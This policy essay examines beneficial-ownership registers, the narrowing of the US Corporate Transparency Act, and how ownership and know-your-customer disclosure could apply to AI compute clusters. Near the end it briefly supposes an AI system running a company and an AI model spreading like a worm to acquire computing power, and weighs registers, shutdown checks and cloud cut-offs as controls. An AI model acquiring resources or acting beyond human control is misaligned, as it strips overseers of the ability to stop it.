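Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost immediately, and several other countries followed. Transparency groups argued that the court had overestimated what the authorities could do alone. In the OpenLux investigation of 2021, journalists had used Luxembourg's open register to trace the owners of thousands of companies, without relying on officials to choose which ones to examine. Campaigners also argued that open registers such as Britain's had caused little documented harm, and that owners in real danger could apply for an exemption.

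The privacy argument is strongest for the owner of a modest family business, whose name matters little to the public and who can't afford protection. It is weaker for someone who controls a large mine through a chain of companies. The court did not distinguish between these owners, because the 2018 rule applied to all of them. But it left room for some access, saying that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information.

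Closing a register to the public also prevents searches of the whole database, such as the one Global Witness used to find probable nominees in Britain. Researchers can't look for patterns across companies if they must name a company before seeing its owner.

The European Union rewrote the rule in 2024. The new directive presumes a legitimate interest for journalists, campaigners and academics whose work is connected with preventing money laundering or terrorist financing. They don't have to prove a separate interest in each company. A register should normally answer an application within 12 working days, and member countries should recognise access granted by one another. The registers must also keep the identities of journalists and campaigners from the owners they look up. Member countries had until 10 July 2026 to put these provisions into national law.

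This restores much of the access that specialist reporters lost, but it is less useful for a resident who wants to know who owns a nearby mine. Its purpose is also narrow, so a researcher who wants to know who controls a country's computing might have to connect the question with financial crime before getting access.

The European ruling and the 2013 American ruling both concerned publication of the information, and neither stopped the authorities from collecting it. The United States later stopped collecting most of it.

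### An American register without American companies

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury. Law enforcement and some other authorities could search the register, but the public could not. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies.

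Courts blocked and unblocked the rule several times in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or companies, and later that month it exempted them through a temporary rule. About 20,000 companies still had to report, all of them foreign companies registered to do business in the United States (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). That is about one in 1,600 of the number originally covered.

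A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Even the foreign companies that must still report do not have to name their American owners. The penalties are unchanged, but they do not apply to companies with no duty to report.

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A Chinese group that forms a subsidiary in California does not have to report who owns the subsidiary, but it might have to report if it registered its Chinese company there directly. A group that wants privacy can therefore choose to form a subsidiary. Beignet Investor LLC, the company behind the Hyperion debt, is registered in Delaware and would also be exempt.

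The Treasury's case rests on the burden for small businesses, most of which are legitimate and have one or two obvious owners. The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and "would not be highly useful" to investigators. Open Ownership replied in its *Comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule* (2025) that the Treasury had not shown this. It cited a 2024 trial in which about 100 federal staff made 1,700 searches in six months or less, when only about 6 million companies had reported.

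That is about 17 searches per person in a database less than a fifth full, which is decent evidence that investigators wanted the information, but it doesn't show how many cases the searches helped to solve. Open Ownership also cites more than 1.6 million companies that banks and others had named in suspicious activity reports over about five years. This figure shows how often investigators might need an owner's name, but it isn't a count of criminal companies, because a suspicious activity report is only a lead.

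Open Ownership's strongest point is that a foreigner could ask an American to act as the owner of record, and the register would then contain no name at all, because American owners don't have to be reported. The group also expects the United States to fail the FATF's next assessment on company ownership. The FATF had raised the country's grade in March 2024, largely because of the Act. FATF grades poorly predicted whether providers asked for identification, so a lower grade would matter more as diplomatic pressure than as a measure of secrecy.

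### A valid law with little left in it

While the Treasury was narrowing the Act, the courts were deciding whether it was constitutional. A group of small businesses argued that the Act exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce and amounted to an unreasonable search. Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* reports that an appeals court rejected both arguments on 16 December 2025. The court held that anonymous corporate activity, taken together, could affect interstate commerce.

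The businesses asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The docket, U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-1201* (2026), shows that the government filed its opposition on 21 August 2026, a week after the final exemption took effect, so the administration was defending a law it had just stopped applying to almost everyone. The Court declined the case and a similar challenge on the first day of its new term in October, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The appeals court's decision therefore stands, although the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case does not amount to approval of the law.

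On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued FinCEN over the exemption. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), 99.9% of businesses are exempt. The states argue that FinCEN violated the Act, skipped required consultations and gave no reasonable explanation for its decision. The difficult question for the court is whether a power to exempt a class of companies includes the power to exempt nearly all of them. Congress wrote a broad exemption clause, but it would be odd if Congress created a register of 32 million companies and meant to let the Treasury cut the register to 20,000.

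The timing matters because FinCEN also plans to delete the information that American companies and owners have already reported. It announced the deletion with the final rule and expects to sweep the database once, leaving any American data in filings made after 10 February 2027. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues, but it was unclear whether the deletion had already begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win after the data is deleted, the court can restore the duty to report, but millions of companies would have to file again. Records of former owners might be gone, including some that investigators needed.

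Congress may settle the question first. Transparency International U.S.'s *House Committee Approves Bill* (2026) reports that a House committee narrowly approved a bill against the Act on 21 April 2026. The bill would exclude all domestic companies and owners by statute, according to *Just the FACTs* (2026), a newsletter from the FACT Coalition, which also supports the Act. If the bill passed, the states' argument that FinCEN had exceeded its powers would no longer help them, and a future Treasury could not restore the duty without another vote in Congress.

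Banks are the main remaining check. They still have to ask many corporate customers to name their beneficial owners when opening an account, under a separate rule that FinCEN says it will revise. But an investigator would first have to know which bank to ask, and a company that owns a building but has no bank account of its own may never be asked who owns it.

### The readers lose their funding

Disclosure also depends on people who are paid to read what is disclosed, and many of them lost American funding in 2025. The new administration froze foreign aid in January and announced in March that it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the US government's aid agency. USAID had supported the EITI's international secretariat since 2006 and paid for anti-corruption work in many producing countries. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists who often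 trace hidden company owners, laid off about a fifth of its staff after losing its American grants.

None of this repealed a reporting duty, so a mining company still had to publish the same figures, but a local group that used to compare them with the contract might have closed. The EITI's other donors and private foundations continued their support. Nobody has measured how many investigations ended.

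The American authorities who could act on payment reports also scaled back their work on foreign corruption. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded its team for recovering the assets of corrupt foreign officials, and the president paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law behind the Och-Ziff settlement. Enforcement resumed in June under narrower guidelines, which give priority to bribery that harms identifiable American companies. Prosecutors who received a payment report pointing to a bribe in an African oil ministry would therefore have less reason to take the case unless an American competitor had been harmed.

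## Applying the three rules to compute clusters

While the US Treasury was exempting American companies from its ownership register, other US rules made the ownership of computing more important. Since September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued three export rules that depend on who owns a company that buys or rents chips, and two are in force. The rules mostly concern parent companies rather than the people behind them, and the information goes to sellers and officials, not to the public.

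### Export rules based on the parent company

The third is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which BIS has suspended. The Entity List names particular organisations, so a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on it, as Inspur could through Aivres. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50% of it between them. The rule applies the 50% test at each link in the ownership chain. If a listed company owns half of A and A owns half of B, the rule covers B, even though the listed company's indirect stake in B is only 25%. A 49% stake falls outside the rule even if the listed owner picks the directors, but the seller should treat the stake as a warning sign and investigate.

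The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended its affiliates rule for one year in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce, so the rule's future may depend more on trade talks than on whether sellers can trace subsidiaries.

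A second rule, in force since January 2026, lets American companies apply to sell chips to China up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the seller to describe how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers, and to list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The checks on the chips are stronger than those on the customers. An independent American laboratory with no stake in any party to the sale has to test a sample of the chips. No independent body has to check the list of users, which comes mainly from the buyer, although BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the application.

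The newest rule closes much of the rental loophole. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't safely avoid asking.

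Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold while drawing only about one megawatt. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's work among several buildings. The rule also applies if the use changes after the sale, even if the chips have passed to someone who had no part in it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

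Because this rule depends on the customer's parent, it could have applied to Megaspeed, whose registered parent was in Singapore but whose main customers were Chinese. It would not help with a customer whose own parent was a front. An owner can also move the ultimate parent's address without giving up control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Treasury, which told American companies to stop reporting their owners, thus helped write a rule that requires sellers to trace the owners of foreign companies.

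### Proposals that mention clusters but not their owners

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to a register of clusters. It required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster to report its location and computing power to the government, and it required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for both duties in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither proposal appears to have become final.

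*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three larger bills that Congress is now considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have AI models tested and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The comparison describes no duty to report who owns a cluster. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) doesn't describe one either. It summarizes the original FRONTIER Act and covers audits, incident reports and risk assessments by developers.

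The SAFE AI Act could still lead to such a duty. Under the draft, the regulator could require companies to comply with limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing is the most measurable of these inputs, and a regulator could not enforce a limit on it without knowing which clusters a developer uses, including rented ones. The sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

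Two narrower bills would produce regular reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a federal bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. In California, a bill introduced on 7 December would make large developers publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing between research, reducing risks and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Because the federal reports would cover sites and the Californian ones developers, a reader would still need a way to link sites to developers.

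| Rule or proposal | What it requires about owners or users | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | Sellers must find out whether listed companies own half of a buyer | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Rule on H200-class sales to China | A list of certain remote users, including by ultimate parent | In force |
| Remote-access rule | A licence that depends on the cloud customer's ultimate parent | In force, open for comment |
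| Customer checks by cloud providers | Identity of foreign customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final |
| Reports on large clusters | Possession, location and computing power | Order revoked in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | No ownership duty in published summaries | Not law |
| Federal bill on environmental reports | None described | Not law |
| California bill on computing | How each large developer divides its computing | Introduced on 7 December |

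The European Union's 2023 energy-efficiency directive already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report the names of their owner and operator. It does not require them to name their beneficial owners or tenants.

### What a cloud provider could check

Cloud companies have information that share registers lack, because they send the bills. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government put this to use with a scheme modelled on the checks that banks carry out. It would work roughly as follows:

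1. The government sets a threshold for the total amount of computing a customer uses, high enough to leave ordinary customers alone. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.
2. The provider adds up each customer's use from its billing records and begins the checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
3. The customer hands over its incorporation papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. It also explains what the computing is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.
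4. The provider compares these details with government registries and sanctions lists.
5. If the customer fits a "high-risk" profile defined by the government, the provider reports it. Warning signs include unclear funding, ties to a country of concern and an order for far more computing than leading models need.
6. The provider keeps records, watches for changes in use, and refuses or cuts off customers whom the law bars.

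The second step is mostly arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% efficiency would perform 4 × 10^18. A common estimate is that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations. These chips would need 58 days to perform that many, and a one-gigawatt cluster like Abilene, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 16 hours. A threshold fixed in 2023 would by now cover many customers who are far from the frontier. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

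They preferred controls on cloud access to controls on chips because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. For the same reason, they opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, who they thought would switch to suppliers the United States couldn't monitor. The remote-access rule is stricter than their proposal, which would have restricted only companies on the Entity List.

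A developer could evade such a scheme by dividing an order among several cloud companies. Some American bank customers did this with their deposits because banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress later made the practice a crime. The cloud companies would need to compare customer lists to notice a divided order, and competition law may restrict that. Weak enforcement could also undermine the scheme. Regulators barely enforced the bank reporting rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The British and Canadian payment laws may still be in the period before their first penalty.

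The beneficial-owner check also has the usual weakness of an ownership threshold, which Egan and Heim set at 25%, following the American ownership register. Four relatives with 24% each could pass unless someone noticed that they acted together. But a cloud company with a dozen customers of this size can investigate each one, unlike a firm that sells thousands of shell companies, and it has a reason to find out whether a customer can pay.

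*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for providers, with four parts. As *securers*, they would protect the site and stored models from theft. As *record keepers*, they would log who used how much computing, which would help investigators after an accident. As *verifiers*, they would confirm a customer's identity and check some of its claims about its work. As *enforcers*, they would deny computing to customers who broke the rules. Governments already use airlines in this way, to check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding.

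Providers could do much of this without reading a customer's data. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical measurements are probably enough to distinguish a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and to estimate its size. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

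Both proposals are weaker when there is no outside customer. Google owns the chips that Google DeepMind uses, so a check by Google would hardly be independent. Heim and colleagues say that a developer should not escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal. For such companies, the government would have to inspect the records itself or appoint someone to do it.

### How a cluster differs from a mine

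A mining company that dislikes a disclosure rule can leave, but the copper stays, and the next company to mine it faces the same rule. Chips can be shipped anywhere within days. By Epoch AI's estimate, servers and network equipment, which trucks can carry away, make up more than two-thirds of a cluster's cost. Few owners would move a whole cluster, because they would need another site with a gigawatt of power and cooling. They are more likely to choose a different country before building, or to ship out a few thousand chips without an outsider noticing. To detect those shipments, a register of sites would need to include the chips' serial numbers, or at least regular counts.

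Mining licences also give governments power that they often lack over data centres. In most countries the state owns the minerals, so it can refuse a licence to a company that will not name its owners. A data centre may need only a building permit, an air-quality permit and a connection to the electricity grid, often from different local or regional bodies. These bodies may ask for little information, as the building record at Abilene shows.

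An export licence is the nearest equivalent of a mining licence, because a government can require disclosure before the chips leave. Export licences don't cover clusters in the United States, where most of the largest ones are. For those, the grid connection may be the best point at which to require disclosure, since the utility has to know who will pay for the power, and regulators in Louisiana already relied on a parent company's guarantee at Hyperion. Such a rule would not cover a site that ran entirely on its own gas turbines.

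Payment reports transfer less well to compute clusters. Mines pay royalties because they extract something that belongs to the public, and the reports exist to track that money. Data centres pay no royalties and often receive tax relief. Most of the money moves between private companies, and the mining laws don't cover those payments. A local government could publish the tax relief it grants much as a mining country publishes the royalties it receives, but requiring companies to disclose rent and chip purchases would take a new law with a different justification.

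Computing has one clear advantage over minerals, because a few companies design nearly all the leading AI chips, while thousands buy and sell minerals. If Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a handful of others had to report each large sale, a government would have a nearly complete list of first buyers outside China. Later buyers would be harder to find, as Aivres's sales to Megaspeed suggest. A supplier that has also lent money to its customer may not want to learn something that would end the relationship.

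Timing may be the biggest difference between mines and compute clusters. Mining licences run for decades and usually can't pass to another company without the government's consent. A cluster can change users through a private contract, without a sale of shares, as Colossus 1 did when Anthropic took it over. EITI figures may appear two years late, which is tolerable for a copper mine, but a cluster rented on 90 days' notice could change tenants eight times in that period. A useful rule would require an update within days of a change in who uses the computing power, even if no shares were sold.

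### An invented one-gigawatt cluster

Suppose a company called Ridgeway Property owns a one-gigawatt site in a country other than the United States or China. Ridgeway is a special-purpose vehicle that spent $12 billion on land, buildings and power equipment. An infrastructure fund with hundreds of small investors holds 80% of it, and a foreign government's investment fund holds 20%. Under a private shareholders' agreement, the state fund can veto any change of operator.

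The operator, a cloud company, rents the buildings for 15 years at $1.2 billion a year. It has filled them with $26 billion of servers and network equipment, borrowing $8 billion of that from the chip supplier with the chips as security. An AI developer, the tenant, rents all the computing for $12 billion a year and decides what to train. The local council would normally charge $100 million a year in property tax but has waived $80 million of it. These numbers are invented, though the construction and equipment costs follow Epoch AI's model.

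An ownership register with a 25% threshold would leave out the state fund. It might list only the infrastructure fund's managers, because no investor in that fund holds a large share. A 10% threshold would add the foreign government and its 20% stake. The veto would appear only if the register also covered control by means other than ownership and Ridgeway declared the veto. Neither threshold would include the operator or the developer, since they don't own Ridgeway. To include them, the register would have to list the companies attached to a site, with a separate ownership entry for each, much as the EITI attaches its entries to a mining licence.

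The published lease would identify the operator and show that it had the whole site for 15 years. It would also contain the lender's right to take over the building and the landlord's right to approve a new operator. Someone who read only the lease might conclude that the infrastructure fund, with 80% of the shares, could decide who ran the cluster, because the state fund's veto is in the shareholders' agreement. They would also miss the developer's rights, which are in its contract with the operator. The relevant parts of all three agreements would therefore have to be public, along with any later changes.

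Payment reports would add the following:

| Payment | Amount | What a report would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Property tax | $20 million a year | Ridgeway's name and the council's income | The operator, developer and lenders |
| Tax relief | $80 million a year | The cost of the deal to the council | Which company keeps the benefit |
| Rent | $1.2 billion a year | The operator's link to the site | The developer and the veto |
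| Computing fees | $12 billion a year | The developer, and roughly how much computing it uses | What it runs, and anyone it sublets to |
| Chip purchases | $26 billion, with network equipment | Who first owned the chips, and roughly how many there were | Later sales, and who uses the chips |
| Supplier finance | $8 billion | The supplier's interest in the operator's survival | The terms on which it could seize the chips |

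A law copied from mining would require companies to disclose only the first line, because that is the only payment to a government, and it is one six-hundredth of what the developer pays for computing. The line on computing fees is the most useful for finding who directs the cluster, and the one companies would fight hardest to keep private. The lease would help show who benefits from the tax relief. If the operator has agreed to pay the property tax on top of its rent, as is common, the $80 million goes to a cloud company that may never have appeared before the council.

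Reports from both sides of a sale would also allow a check like the EITI's reconciliation. If the supplier reported selling the operator $26 billion of equipment and the operator could account for only $24 billion at the site, someone would have to find the rest. It might be in a warehouse or on a ship, or the operator might have sold it to a buyer who could not have bought it directly.

Now suppose that the developer sublets 1% of the cluster to a company with a parent in China. The shares, the lease and the rent stay the same, so a register would not show the change. But 1% of 850,000 H100-equivalents is 8,500, about 11 times the threshold in the American remote-access rule. The operator would have a good chance of finding out under Egan and Heim's customer checks, which cover subletting. Those checks would miss the state fund, which is an owner and not a customer, but a register would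 reveal it.

### Objections and replies

Operators may object that a public list of clusters would help spies and saboteurs. Satellite images and permits already reveal the buildings, and naming the shareholders adds little danger. The tenant's name is more sensitive because a thief could use it to identify which building may hold valuable models, though companies often announce large deals. An ownership register should omit floor plans, network layouts and guard arrangements, and a government could withhold the tenant's name for a military cluster.

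The case for trade secrecy is strongest for prices. If a cloud company's rivals knew what it paid for chips, they could demand the same discount, and a developer's monthly computing bill might reveal when it was about to train a new model. Mining companies predicted similar harm from publishing their contracts, and no disaster followed, but mining moves more slowly than AI. A sensible compromise would be to publish who can use, sell or shut down the machines and keep prices confidential for at least a few years. Readers could answer most questions about control from the clauses on termination, assignment and default, which don't contain prices.

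Privacy is a smaller problem here than in a general company register because a list of very large clusters would cover perhaps a few hundred companies rather than millions of family businesses. The list would still name some individuals, so the reasoning of the EU's privacy ruling could apply to it. A public entry could give a name, a country and the kind of control but omit birth dates and home addresses. Owners in real danger could ask for an exemption.

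The objection that developers would relocate is harder to answer. Companies that had to report payments lost mining business to competitors that didn't, according to Rauter, and a developer has more freedom than a miner in choosing a site. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme would fail in the long run if AI work moved to countries with weaker oversight. A rule attached to the chips would be harder to avoid, because buyers in any country would have to accept it to get Nvidia's products. But it would not cover clusters built with Huawei's chips, and a strict rule might make those chips more attractive. It is unknown how many owners would move just to avoid publicity, but power, construction time and export licences probably matter more to most of them.

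State-owned clusters pose a different problem because a government is unlikely to punish itself for hiding one. The EITI's rule for state companies, which is to name the state as owner and not a minister, is a reasonable minimum. Governments may accept this for civilian clusters, as they have long published details of their scientific supercomputers. Defence ministries won't, and no one running a foreign register can make them. A register could still record that a site exists and that its owner has refused to give details, so that readers don't assume an empty entry means a private company with no large shareholders.

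Ownership rules also assume that the search for an owner will end with a person who makes decisions. Suppose an AI system runs a company, choosing its suppliers and deciding what to train on rented chips. The law does not let an AI system own shares, so the search would still end with a founder or the trustees of a foundation. The entry would be accurate, but the person named might have no more say in the company's decisions than a nominee does. Egan and Heim touch on a related case, in which an AI model spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power. They want providers to check that whoever rents computing power is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop a program with no company behind it, but not one acting through a properly registered company.

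For a company like this, the register could also ask for the name of the person who can shut the AI system down and must respond to legal orders. The company would declare that the system makes its main decisions. Naming this person would achieve little if they could not overrule the system in practice, so an inspector would need to see the shutdown work. The cloud provider would be a useful backup, because it can cut off the computing without the company's cooperation.

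### Who should see the information

Public access would let anyone search for patterns, such as one fund with stakes in a dozen clusters, or one director who fronts for several. Residents could look up a company asking their council for a tax break. But every sensitive detail would have to be removed before publication, and companies would press for narrow disclosure requirements. A fully public register might therefore contain less information than a confidential one.

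If only the regulator could see the information, as under the American export rules, companies could hand over prices, contracts and customer lists. This suits an agency with enough staff and the will to act, but outsiders can't tell whether the agency has either. Other companies also can't use the information to check their own customers, as with Singapore's closed register in the Megaspeed case. A confidential register is also easy to abandon, because few people outside the government would be using it.

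A tiered system would divide the information by how useful and how sensitive it was. For the Ridgeway site, it might look like this:

| Who has access | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Ridgeway, its main shareholders including the foreign state, the operator, the developer, approximate capacity and tax relief |
| Approved journalists, researchers and campaign groups | Named beneficial owners, the veto, and the clauses on use, termination and default |
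| Regulators | Full contracts, payments, prices, chip serial numbers and large subtenants |

Chip suppliers and lenders have a good reason to know who is behind a customer, but Google both designs chips and competes with developers that rent them, so it should not be able to browse a rival's contracts. Suppliers and lenders could instead submit specific yes-or-no questions to the register, such as whether a buyer has an owner, creditor or large customer in a restricted country. A supplier that received a "yes" would have to investigate before shipping.

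With tiered access, someone has to decide who counts as a journalist, and a hostile government could use that power to exclude its critics. The European Union's presumption in favour of journalists and campaigners reduces this risk, but a register of clusters would need a broader purpose than fighting financial crime. It would also need to let approved readers search all the entries at once, so they could see how many clusters the state fund partly owned.
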